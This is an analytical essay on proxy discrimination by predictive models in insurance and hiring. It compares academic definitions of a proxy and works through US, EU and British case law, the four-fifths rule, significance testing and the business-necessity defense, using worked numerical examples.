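Better direct data make more difference. Suppose D predicts claims only because people with D are more likely to brake hard. Hard brakers have a claim rate of 25 percent and everyone else 5 percent, with or without D. If 75 percent of people with D brake hard and 25 percent of people without D do, the overall rates are again 20 and 10 percent. Once the insurer records braking, neither D nor its proxy X adds anything to the prediction. Prince and Schwarcz expect this to happen in car insurance as devices that record driving become common. For opaque and indirect proxies, the problem lasts only until the missing data are collected, but for a purely causal trait like the Huntington's variant, there is no better variable to find.

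Basing prices on braking ends the proxy discrimination in this example but increases the disparity. People with D now pay on average for a 20 percent risk and people without it for a 10 percent risk, a gap six times as large as the one X produced. Careful drivers with D gain, since they now pay for a 5 percent risk. Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws against using directly predictive traits exist mainly to prevent bad outcomes for protected groups, and that the reasons for those outcomes are secondary. If so, it is a little odd that their definition of proxy discrimination covers the smaller gap and not the larger one.

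A firm may also decline to collect the better data. Sloan and Warner (2019), in *The Proxy Problem*, write that developers use proxies when they can't measure the relevant attribute directly or when doing so is too expensive. Prince and Schwarcz note that if better data exist but a firm leaves them out of its model, the proxy discrimination continues, changing only from opaque to indirect.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

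*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) builds a test suggested by European and British law from two elements in Tschantz's survey. Proxy capacity is how well a variable reveals the trait, and proxy use is whether the decision depends on that variable. The test does not depend on why the variable is useful. Proxy use is a causal question that an auditor can often investigate by changing the variable and checking whether the prediction changes. A model can have proxy capacity without proxy use, like a pneumonia detector whose X-ray images reveal race but whose decisions do not rely on it.

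Weerts and colleagues want to identify direct discrimination, which a firm generally cannot justify, so they set a strict test for capacity. Courts require an "inextricable link" between the criterion and the trait. In the leading British case, *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. The rule never mentioned sex, but it could disadvantage only men. British courts accept such a link if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait, even if some people with the trait are not disadvantaged.

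*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a similar definition in formal logic, in which an explanation for a decision omits the trait but applies only to people who share it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is somewhat less strict. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, even though some people might wear such a sign for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that the link between a variable and a protected trait has to be close to deterministic. Several variables together can create such a link. For example, if a school once admitted only boys, attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, but everyone above a certain age who attended is a man.

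Proxy use requires that the criterion significantly influence the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. If a claimant shows both elements and was treated worse as a result, the firm generally cannot justify the treatment. Accuracy is not a defense either. In 2011 the same court ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, although gender helps predict claims.

Feature X from the worked example would fail the capacity test because 40 percent of the people with X do not have D. An insurer that used X could face a claim of indirect discrimination and try to justify its prices, while Prince and Schwarcz would call this practice proxy discrimination.

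The reverse can happen too. Tschantz imagines a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women that uses a visitor's locker room to predict which exit they will use. The locker room reveals sex almost perfectly, but it predicts the exit because of the building's layout. If visitors at one exit got worse service as a result, the practice might pass the test for capacity and use without meeting Prince and Schwarcz's second condition.

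Weerts and colleagues warn that their test is not exhaustive. A model that does not meet it may still discriminate directly in some other way, so a developer cannot use the test to certify a model as lawful.

### When the law should treat a proxy as the trait

Hellman doubts that anyone can find a single correct definition of "proxy", because people use the word for several different relationships. She argues that for discrimination law, it matters more whether to treat a decision based on the proxy as if it were based on the trait itself. If it is treated that way, the decision-maker has to meet the heavier burden of justification that applies to the trait, though this does not in itself make the decision wrong or illegal.

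Whether a variable is a proxy depends partly on what discrimination is. In one of Hellman's examples, Jack is choosing between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack consciously rejects race as a factor, but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race, and hires Jane. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused the decision, which is Hellman's view, but not if it depends on the decision-maker's own reasons. A model has no reasons of its own, so if reasons were what mattered, its use of learned proxies would almost never count as discrimination.

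Whether a variable counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects certain traits. Hellman believes treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. She would therefore treat using a proxy like using the trait itself only if it sends a similar message. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, meets this standard. Using ZIP codes is less clear-cut but plausibly meets it, because people associate them with the history of redlining. A university's preference for applicants whose parents did not graduate from college does not meet it, even if the university adopted the preference to admit more Black and Latino students.

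The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives history a more direct role. As Hellman describes Johnson's account, a variable is a proxy if past discrimination against a group explains why the variable picks out the people it does, even if it no longer correlates with group membership. This covers ZIP codes, but Hellman thinks it misses the Facebook group, because people with a genetic risk would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. Hellman's version of the example, however, omits the group's aim of widening African Americans' access to testing. If that aim is included, past discrimination might help explain who joins, and membership could be a proxy for race, contrary to Prince and Schwarcz's conclusion.

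Hellman's standard works best for variables whose meaning people recognize. A pattern spread across thousands of mouse positions has no such meaning, so the standard would probably not cover most proxies that AI models learn, however accurately they identify a protected group.

### The hiring game under each account

Tschantz breaks the competing definitions into parts. Besides capacity and use, they include whether the model is not given the trait itself, whether people with the trait get different results, whether using the proxy causes that difference, and whether the model uses the proxy because it reveals the trait. Each part has several versions. Some computer scientists count a variable as a proxy only if the trait causes it. That definition leaves out cases like an employer who might screen out people with high healthcare costs by asking applicants whether they would gather shopping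 carts. Willingness to gather carts and healthcare costs both depend on health, but neither causes the other.

A variable's capacity to serve as a proxy also depends on the population, because it may correlate with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. Tschantz finds no combination of parts that is clearly both necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and treats it as a matter of degree.

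Applied to the hiring game, the accounts give different results:

| Account | What decides the matter | Slow, uneven play as a proxy for the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Whether the pattern predicts ratings because it picks out people with the condition | Unclear, perhaps to a small extent |
| Weerts and colleagues | A near-deterministic link and a significant influence on the score | No, because many people without the condition play the same way |
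| Hellman | Whether the condition causes lower scores, and whether marking down slow play is demeaning | Probably not, because slow clicking has no such meaning |
| Johnson | Whether past discrimination explains whom the pattern picks out | Doubtful, because the condition itself seems to explain the slow play |
| Tschantz | How many of the parts are present, and how strongly | To some degree |

Prince and Schwarcz's answer depends on the employer's staff records. Suppose 200 employees played the game and 43 played slowly, including all three who have the condition. The slow players were 20 percentage points less likely to have a high rating. Even if the condition lowered a person's chance of a high rating by 50 points, perhaps because managers were biased, it would account for only about 3.5 of the 20 points (50 × 3/43). Something else would have to explain the rest, such as quick reactions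 helping anyone in this job.

Whether 3.5 points out of 20 is enough depends on how broadly "at least in part" is read. If the condition had no effect on ratings, the pattern would not be a proxy on this account, yet applicants with the condition would still lose points for playing slowly. The employer can't tell whether the condition affects ratings without knowing which of its staff have it, and even then three people are too few for a reliable estimate.

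## Claims that a proxy was used on purpose

In the United States, using a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment when the decision-maker chose it because of the protected trait it stands in for. A claimant can try to prove this with evidence about the decision-makers. Without such evidence, the claimant has to show that the criterion matches the protected group so closely that using it amounts to using the trait. Courts developed both approaches for human decisions, and both are hard to apply to a proxy that a model learned from data, because nobody chose the proxy and it rarely matches a group closely.

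### Pension status and age

In 1986, the owners of a paper company fired its technical director, Walter Biggins, who was 62 and a few weeks short of the ten years' service he needed to secure his pension. A jury found age discrimination, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, relying heavily on evidence that the company wanted to avoid paying the pension. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

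The justices held that disparate treatment depends on whether the protected trait "actually motivated the employer's decision". Age and years of service usually rise together, but an employer can act on length of service and ignore age, since a worker under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company while an older colleague may have just arrived. Firing Biggins to avoid paying his pension would have rested on an accurate fact about him rather than a stereotype about older workers. It would still have been illegal under a separate law that protects pensions.

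The U.S. Supreme Court left open the possibility that an employer discriminates by age if it targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are likely to be older. Pension status would then be a proxy for age. The law could therefore treat two otherwise identical dismissals differently, depending on the employer's motive. The Court repeated the motive requirement in *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC*, which concerned workers who became disabled after they were eligible to retire, and found no age discrimination.

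Employers seldom admit to a forbidden motive, so claimants usually rely on indirect evidence. Biggins's employer asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement that no other employee had to sign, and gave his younger replacement a less strict one. The Court said that such evidence may well be enough in an ordinary case if the claimant also shows that the employer's stated reason is not believable. An applicant whom a model rejects has less evidence of this kind, because the same model scores everyone. The best evidence would probably be emails about why the firm bought or kept the model.

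### How closely a proxy must fit

Gray hair as a proxy for age is the standard example of a close match. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, borrowed it from an earlier case in *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), a dispute over child-care leave. Polio had left Debra McWright unable to bear children. When she asked the Department of Education for leave to care for an adopted child, her supervisor told her to finish her pending cases first, then assigned her three more the next day. According to her complaint, biological mothers got leave without such conditions.

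The department seemed to want the dates of any leave well in advance, which McWright could not give because she did not know when a child would arrive. The trial judge dismissed her case, reasoning that a fertile woman who chose to adopt would have met the same obstacle. The appeals judges reinstated it, writing that an employer may not evade the law with a technically neutral classification. A few young people have gray hair, but the "fit" between gray hair and age is close enough that an employer could discriminate by age just as easily by using gray hair. A policy against wheelchairs would likewise be discrimination because of disability.

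The judges thought McWright might be able to show "constructive" disparate treatment if a negative attitude toward women who cannot bear children had motivated the rule. They called this part of their reasoning "mere judicial speculation" and decided only that her case could continue, including on a disparate impact theory. The gray-hair example also assumes an employer who wants to evade the law, so it is of limited help against a firm that does not know what its model has learned.

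The Ninth Circuit examined the fit between a proxy and a protected group in more detail in *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020). Andrea Schmitt and Elizabeth Mohundro had disabling hearing loss. Their health plans covered cochlear implants but no other treatment for hearing loss, including hearing aids. The two women argued that "hearing loss" was a proxy for hearing disability. The court accepted that the Affordable Care Act allows such claims. Because the complaint contained no other evidence of intent, the outcome depended on how closely the exclusion matched the group of people with hearing disabilities.

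The exclusion could be a poor proxy for disability in two ways. First, it affected people whose hearing loss was too mild to be a disability. That alone did not defeat the claim, since a company cannot escape liability by also harming some people who are not disabled. But the complaint did not show whether the exclusion mainly affected disabled people. Second, the exclusion spared some disabled people, because Kaiser covered the implants they needed. The court said the claim of proxy discrimination would be weaker if implants served most people with a hearing disability. It upheld the dismissal but let the two women amend their complaint.

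The judges did not say what percentage would count as a sufficient fit. They recognized that the relevant figures might exist only in Kaiser's files, and suggested that the claimants could instead explain how disabled people's needs differ from those of people with milder hearing loss. A job applicant has a similar difficulty, because only the employer can run its model on thousands of people.

Courts have not settled whether a close fit between a proxy and a protected trait is only evidence of a hidden motive or makes the proxy legally equivalent to the trait. This matters for AI because a firm can answer a claim of hidden motive by saying that the training procedure found the pattern and nobody knew, but that answer fails if the proxy is legally equivalent to the trait. The Ninth Circuit used language that supports both readings. It described the use of such a proxy as "constructively,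 facial discrimination", but also asked whether the fit made an inference of discrimination plausible. In *E.S. v. Regence BlueShield* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington classed the proxy theory as "a form of intentional discrimination", which does not resolve the point.

### Whether a firm intends what its model has learned

One view is that a learned proxy cannot amount to disparate treatment, because a model has no motives and the people using it did not select the proxy. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars have assumed something close to this about US law, namely that removing the protected trait from the inputs is enough to avoid disparate treatment unless someone deliberately selects variables to disadvantage a group. Removing the trait would then be close to a complete defense against a disparate treatment claim, even though it does little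 to stop a model from inferring the trait.

The opposing view is that intent can be found in the firm's decisions rather than in the model. Managers choose the target variable and the cut-off, and decide whether to keep using the model. If they know that it gives lower scores to people with a certain condition and leave it in place, they have chosen that effect. *Schmitt* offers some support, because the Ninth Circuit held that designing an insurance plan "inherently involves intentional conduct", without asking whether Kaiser bore anyone ill will. But Kaiser's staff had written the exclusion for hearing loss themselves, whereas a model can learn a proxy without anyone writing it.

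The main obstacle to these claims is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so legislators could easily foresee the effect on women. The Court held that discriminatory intent required the state to have chosen the policy at least partly "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it, so awareness was not enough. *Feeney* is a constitutional case, but courts have used the same distinction under anti-discrimination statutes.

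Before anyone has audited the hiring game, the employer does not know that slow, uneven play is associated with the cognitive condition, so it cannot have acted on a supposed correlation. A disparate treatment claim would fail on either view, unless the employer had picked the game in the hope of screening out people with the condition. The fit between proxy and trait would not support the claim either, because only 14 percent of the people flagged by the detector in the earlier example had the condition.

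Now suppose the employer commissions an internal audit. A thousand applicants confidentially report their health, and 20 of them have the condition. Four of those 20 (20 percent) pass the game, compared with 490 of the other 980 (50 percent). The auditor traces most of the gap to one input, how uneven a player's reaction times are. The employer's legal position depends on what it does next and why.

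| Employer's decision after the audit | If only motive counts | If knowing use counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the input because it doesn't want staff with the condition | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| Keeps the input because it makes the model more accurate | Not disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| Keeps the input although removing it would cost nothing | A motive is easy to suspect but still needs proof | Disparate treatment |

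Current law gives the motive requirement stronger support, so the employer in the middle row would probably win. The employer in the last row is harder to defend. Legal scholar Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, asks how anyone can credibly claim innocence when a variable correlates conspicuously with race and does little for a lawful goal. The same doubt applies to this employer, which has no obvious business reason for keeping the input, and a jury might infer that it wanted the effect. The employer would not need to know which applicants had the condition, just as a manager who turns away gray-haired people does not need to know their ages.

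Knowledge can count for more in claims for damages. Under the age discrimination statute, a claimant who has proved discrimination gets additional damages if the employer knew its conduct was illegal or recklessly disregarded that possibility. This rule concerns what the employer knew about the law, but knowing use comes closer to being enough in disability claims against federally funded programs. In *Schmitt*, the Ninth Circuit said that claimants seeking damages must prove intentional discrimination, which they can do by showing "deliberate indifference". Ignoring an audit like this one looks much more like indifference than never commissioning one does.

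That creates an unfortunate incentive. An employer worried only about claims of disparate treatment may be safer if it never tests its model.

### Proxies chosen to help a group

An employer that changes its criteria after an audit can also face a claim that it used a proxy on purpose, this time from people the new criteria disadvantage. In July 2025, the Attorney General sent federal agencies the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*, a memo mainly about diversity programs. Under the memo, a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if an organization chooses it because it correlates with a protected trait, or to advantage or disadvantage people with that trait.

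The department's examples include asking job applicants for "lived experience" in ways that effectively evaluate their race, and recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition. The department also considers it unlawful to prefer students who are the first in their family to attend college if the purpose is to admit more people of a particular race. But Hellman would not treat such a preference as equivalent to using race.

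As in *Hazen Paper*, the outcome depends on why the criterion was chosen. In Fagan's reverse example, if high test scores combined with hours of volunteer work are common among East Asian applicants, a college could mark down that combination to admit fewer of them. The principle in the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based admissions that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly" would cover both practices. Fagan notes that universities can still use variables that correlate with race if they use them for other reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* shows that the 2026 federal credit rule, which keeps liability only for intentional proxies, has almost the same wording as the guidance.

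The guidance does not bind courts, and the department describes its recommended practices as non-binding suggestions. One is to check neutral criteria for proxy effects before use and document the result. For a predictive model, that means running something like the audit above, but a later claimant might use what the firm learns from it against the firm.

If an audit finds that an input is a proxy for race, the employer's reason for removing it matters. Removing an input because it adds little to the predictions is easier to defend than removing it to hire more people of one race. Removing a proxy for disability carries less legal risk, because the Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without a disability sue because an employer favored people with one.

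### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

European Union law does not require intent for direct discrimination. According to Weerts and colleagues, a claimant can rely on case law to show either that a criterion is inextricably linked to a protected trait or that the trait influenced someone's thinking, even subconsciously.

*Dekker* (1990) illustrates the inextricable link between pregnancy and sex. A Dutch employer considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse her sickness benefits during maternity leave. Although the employer's reason was financial and all the candidates were women, the Court of Justice held that refusing her because of pregnancy was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground.

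Cases about proxies for ethnicity have had less consistent results. In *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted electricity meters in a mainly Roma district on pylons six to seven meters up, too high for customers to read easily. In other districts they were less than two meters from the ground. The company cited tampering and illegal connections as the reason. According to the Bulgarian court, the company used the high meters only in Roma districts and withdrew its requests for expert evidence and witnesses, saying the problem was common knowledge.

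Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and complained about the meters, was not Roma. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2015 that the law protected her anyway, because her complaint was based on the ethnic origin of most of her neighbors. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, the practice was direct discrimination if their ethnicity had led to it. If safety was the only reason, it could still be indirect discrimination. The company settled before the Bulgarian court's final decision, agreeing to change the height of the meters.

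In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a lender that required extra identification from people seeking car loans if their driving licenses showed a birthplace outside Europe's main trading blocs. The applicant was born in the former Yugoslavia. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, as *The definition of discrimination* explains. Course slides from ERA, a European legal training academy, quote the court's reasoning that ethnic origin depends on "a whole number of factors" and that country of birth cannot by itself establish it.

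The district in *CHEZ* was an imperfect proxy too, since people who were not Roma also lived and worked there. But the company used the same practice in different towns where Roma lived, and there was reason to suspect that it did so because of beliefs about them. The lender's rule covered people from a large part of the world and singled out no particular group. A model that uses only country of birth resembles the lender's rule. A model that combines birthplace, surname, first language and neighborhood uses several of the factors that make up ethnic origin, so it could identify members of a single group much more accurately. It is uncertain whether a court would treat that combination as ethnicity.

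### Exact correspondence in British law

British courts also disregard good intentions. In *James v Eastleigh*, the council wanted to help pensioners, so it let people of state pension age swim for free. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay and she did not. The House of Lords held in 1990 that the council's motive was irrelevant, because James would have got in free but for his sex. State pension age differed only by sex, so a rule based on it was equivalent to one based on sex and age.

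*Lee v Ashers* (2018) limits proxy claims. The Christian owners of a Belfast bakery refused to make a cake with the message "Support Gay Marriage". The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom found no direct discrimination by sexual orientation, because the owners objected to the message and would have refused it to any customer. Support for gay marriage was also not a proxy for being gay, because people of every sexual orientation support it.

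Under the British test, a criterion can count as a proxy for a protected group even if it misses some members of the group, but not if it also harms outsiders. The *Schmitt* standard is less strict about harm to outsiders and stricter about missed members.

| Criterion | People harmed who have the trait | People with the trait who are harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy, in *Dekker* | All | A minority of women |
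| State pension age, in *James* | All | Only men aged 60 to 64 |
| Support for gay marriage, in *Lee* | Some | Some |
| Excluded hearing treatments, in *Schmitt* | Unknown | Unknown |
| A flag from the example detector | 14 percent | 80 percent |

A learned proxy usually fails the European and British test because training favors patterns that give useful predictions, even if they don't match the protected trait exactly. The example detector clears 90 percent of the people without the condition. It would have to clear about 99.98 percent of them for 99 percent of its flags to be right.

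The gap is smaller for common traits. If half of all applicants were women, a detector of women with the same 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would be right about 89 percent of the people it flagged. The test is therefore hardest to meet for rare conditions, even when the model detects them just as well. In the example of women, 11 percent of the people harmed would still be men, so the detector would probably not satisfy a British court. A claimant might do better to search the model for a narrower pattern, such as attendance at a women's college, that lowers scores only for women.

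A claimant might also challenge the managers' ratings. If managers marked colleagues down because of the condition, even without realizing it, the ratings could be directly discriminatory, and a model trained on them might repeat that treatment. Weerts and colleagues point out that judges have handled subconscious bias intuitively and case by case, which leaves claimants no clear test to apply to a model.

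## Disparate impact claims and the defense of business necessity

Most learned proxies don't support a disparate treatment claim because nobody chose them and they rarely match a protected group closely. They can still support a disparate impact claim, which depends on a practice's effects and on whether the employer can justify the practice. With a predictive model, the dispute is mostly about the justification, since training keeps a proxy only if it helps predict what the employer wants to know.

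### The three steps

Disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Before Title VII took effect in 1965, the company employed Black workers at a North Carolina plant only in its lowest-paid department. On the day the law took effect, it added two general aptitude tests to the high school diploma it already required for the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. White employees hired without a diploma were doing those jobs well.

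The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees, according to Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The Court held that an employer, regardless of intent, could not use a requirement that excluded Black applicants unless it could show that the requirement related to job performance.

Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), has three steps:

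1. The claimant shows that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact on the basis of a listed trait.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

The second step puts the burden of proof on the employer. In 1989, in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, the U.S. Supreme Court had said that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the claimant had to disprove it. Congress reversed that rule in 1991. The change helps applicants whom a model rejects, because the employer or its vendor holds nearly all the evidence about how the model works.

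### Measuring the disparity

Suppose 1,000 applicants from the racial majority and 100 from a minority play the hiring game. In the majority group 500 pass (50 percent), and in the minority group 30 pass (30 percent). The ratio of the minority pass rate to the majority pass rate is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Applicants with the cognitive condition would use a separate rule in the Americans with Disabilities Act on tests that screen out disabled people.

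That is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio under this threshold as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines that the EEOC moved to withdraw in 2026, according to the law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that it was only ever a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Software developers often treat it as the legal definition of discrimination, but courts have found disparate impact at ratios above 0.80 and rejected claims at ratios below it.

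Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying pass rate, here 530 out of 1,100, or 48.2 percent:

standard error = √(0.482 × 0.518 × (1/1,000 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.052

gap ÷ standard error = 0.20 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 3.8

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 7,000 times. The Supreme Court has treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious, so the claimant has good evidence of a disparity.

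The four-fifths rule and the significance test can disagree. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have found adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, too small to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. In very large samples, small gaps can be significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 50 and 49 percent are more than four standard errors apart, although the ratio is 0.98. For this reason, *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that significance tests have little practical value for big data and proposes replacing them with flexible tests of reasonableness.

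The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that half the majority and 30 percent of the minority pass. If the employer moves only the cut-off, the results are:

| Majority pass rate | Minority pass rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 77.6% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.35 |

The same model therefore satisfies the four-fifths rule at an employer that accepts almost every applicant and fails it badly at one that accepts few. A vendor's claim that its model complies with the rule can be true only for a particular cut-off and group of applicants.

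Parties may also dispute which applicants to compare, because courts usually look at qualified people in the relevant labor market. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim argues that a claimant should be able to rely on the model's results on its own training data, since the developer has already treated those people as representative. She would not let an employer use a result showing no disparity in the same data as proof that the model is fair to real applicants. That seems right for the hiring game, because its training data come from current staff, who may include few minority workers.

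### What causes the gap

A gap of 3.8 standard errors makes chance an unlikely explanation, but many other explanations remain. Suppose that 60 percent of people with experience in customer support pass the game, and 20 percent of people without it, whatever their race. If 750 of the 1,000 majority applicants have experience but only 25 of the 100 minority applicants do, the results are:

Majority: 750 × 60% + 250 × 20% = 500

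Minority: 25 × 60% + 75 × 20% = 30

These figures are the same as the original ones, even though the game treats equally experienced applicants alike. A claimant who has only the totals cannot tell this case apart from one in which the model has learned a proxy for race.

An employer may still be liable when groups score differently because their experience differs. Duke Power had not created the gap in schooling between Black and white men in North Carolina, but its diploma rule disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate because of that gap. Similarly, a game that rewards experience can cause a disparate impact, and courts consider at the second step whether the job requires that experience. The employer has a better argument if the gap in scores comes from who applied. For example, a recruitment drive might attract many minority applicants with little experience and lower the minority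 pass rate, which the 1978 guidelines allow for.

### One practice or a hundred inputs

The claimant must also identify the practice that causes the disparity. Swisher considers this an unrealistic burden when a model uses a hundred inputs, because the disparity may come from how the inputs interact rather than from any single one.

Suppose, for example, that the game's model rejects only players who are both slow to respond and unsteady with the mouse. In each group, half the players are slow and half are unsteady. The two behaviors are independent in the majority group, so 25 percent of its players show both, but they tend to occur together in the minority group, where 45 percent show both. An auditor who checked each input separately would find no difference between the groups, yet the model passes 75 percent of the majority group and 55 percent of the minority group.

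Under Title VII, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a model is easier to challenge than a human decision-maker, because it is a single process that applies the same criteria to everyone and that an expert can run again with altered inputs. They contrast this with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that about 1.5 million women could not sue as one class over pay and promotion decisions that Wal-Mart had left to thousands of local managers. Even language models that vary their answers at random produce stable patterns across many applicants. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which such models' evaluations of about 361,000 resumes differed consistently by race and sex.

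*Mobley v. Workday* gives this argument some support. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software and got none. According to Swisher, some rejections arrived at two in the morning. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. In 2025 it described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" and gave applicants preliminary permission to sue together in a nationwide collective action. That decision did not establish that Workday's system caused a disparity, and employers may have configured or weighted the system differently.

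A claimant also needs access to the version of the model that made the decision. Kim and Eisler accept that claimants usually lack the data to use the advantage they describe. If a vendor retrains its model every month, the version that rejected an applicant may no longer exist by trial.

A model treated as one practice is still separate from the rest of the hiring process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written exam eliminated a disproportionate share of Black candidates for promotion, but the employer then promoted 22.9 percent of all the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a fair "bottom line" was no defense, because the candidates who failed the exam had lost the chance to compete. An employer therefore can't defend the hiring game by correcting the racial balance at the interview stage. Pauline Kim would allow that defense for algorithms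 because it would encourage employers to audit the whole process, but it would leave minority applicants whom the game wrongly rejected without a remedy.

### Whether accuracy is a justification

At the second step, employers traditionally rely on validation studies, which show that a test measures or predicts something important to the job. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that most predictive models would meet this standard, because a practice can count as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find whatever predicts it.

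*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explains to the EEOC how a court would assess the business necessity defense. The court would first ask whether the target variable matters for the job. If it does, the 1978 guidelines let the employer show either that the model's scores correlate with job performance (criterion-related validity) or that they measure a human trait the job requires, such as honesty (construct validity). Either way, the model "need not be perfect". The testimony distinguishes models that discriminate because they are inaccurate, which the law can in principle address, from models that are "too good", whose accuracy comes from real differences between groups. An accurate model with a legitimate target would probably satisfy the defense.

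The standard is low if an employer needs to show only a statistically significant correlation between scores and performance. Among 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.03 is about three standard errors from zero, although the scores account for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in performance.

Prince and Schwarcz conclude that disparate impact liability in its current form cannot control learned proxies. By definition, a learned proxy helps the model predict a legitimate target, so the firm can easily show business necessity. The claimant will also struggle to suggest an alternative, because the model already predicts the target very well. They think the doctrine works better against a firm that chose a proxy on purpose, since the claimant can expose the firm's stated justification as a pretext.

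The earlier insurance example, in which feature X predicted claims only because it was more common among people with trait D, illustrates their point. X would pass a validation study because its correlation with claims is real. Testing people with and without D separately would show that X predicts nothing within either group. A court could detect a pure proxy by requiring this second test, but the firm would need to know who has D, and a proxy with some predictive power of its own would still pass.

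Pauline Kim replies that correlation alone should not satisfy the statute. If "job related" means only "statistically correlated", every reasonably built model passes, and the test is a tautology. She would require the employer to prove two things:

- **The model is statistically valid.** The employer has to show that errors, unrepresentative samples or biased records have not distorted the correlation. Claimants can't realistically do this, because they would have to audit data they have never had access to.
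- **The relationship means something.** One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. Perhaps some unmeasured quality explains both, or perhaps it was a coincidence. If nobody can tell what drives the model's scores, Kim would not let the employer justify them by correlation alone.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) reach a similar result in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a mock court opinion in which an employer must show that its model's scores track job performance and explain why they do.

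Kim bases this partly on judges' tendency to defer to an employer's view of which skills a job needs. An employer that uses data mining may never have formed a view for them to defer to. She also argues that the statute's separate protection for professionally developed ability tests does not cover these models, because they identify behavior that correlates with success and do not test ability. An employer could argue that a reaction game does test an ability, but it would then have to specify that ability.

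The demand for an explanation is the weaker half of Kim's proposal because plausible explanations are easy to invent after the fact. The employer in the hiring game could say that customer support requires quick reactions, whether or not that is why the pattern predicts ratings. Even a true explanation may not help the claimant, because a proxy that has been explained can still be useful only because it tracks the protected trait. The demand for statistical validity has clearer consequences, since it makes the employer defend its data, which are the weakest point of many models. But Kim is proposing how courts should apply the statute, and a court that follows the older testing cases could still accept a good correlation as enough.

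### When the target is biased

A validation study compares the model's scores with a record of performance. If that record contains the same bias the model learned, the study will make the biased scores look valid.

Suppose 200 people work in customer support, half of them from a minority group. In each group, half the workers are good at the job. Managers give high ratings to 50 percent of the majority workers but only 30 percent of the minority workers. A model trained on these ratings uses a pattern of play that happens to separate the two groups perfectly, and it gives the majority workers higher scores. In the validation study, 50 percent of the high scorers have high ratings, compared with 30 percent of the low scorers. The gap is 2.9 standard errors, so the model looks valid. But half the high scorers and half the low scorers are good at the job, so the scores don't predict who does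 the job well.

More data won't fix this. With 20,000 workers, the same gap would be about 29 standard errors. Barocas and Selbst testified that the computer takes its training examples as "ground truth".

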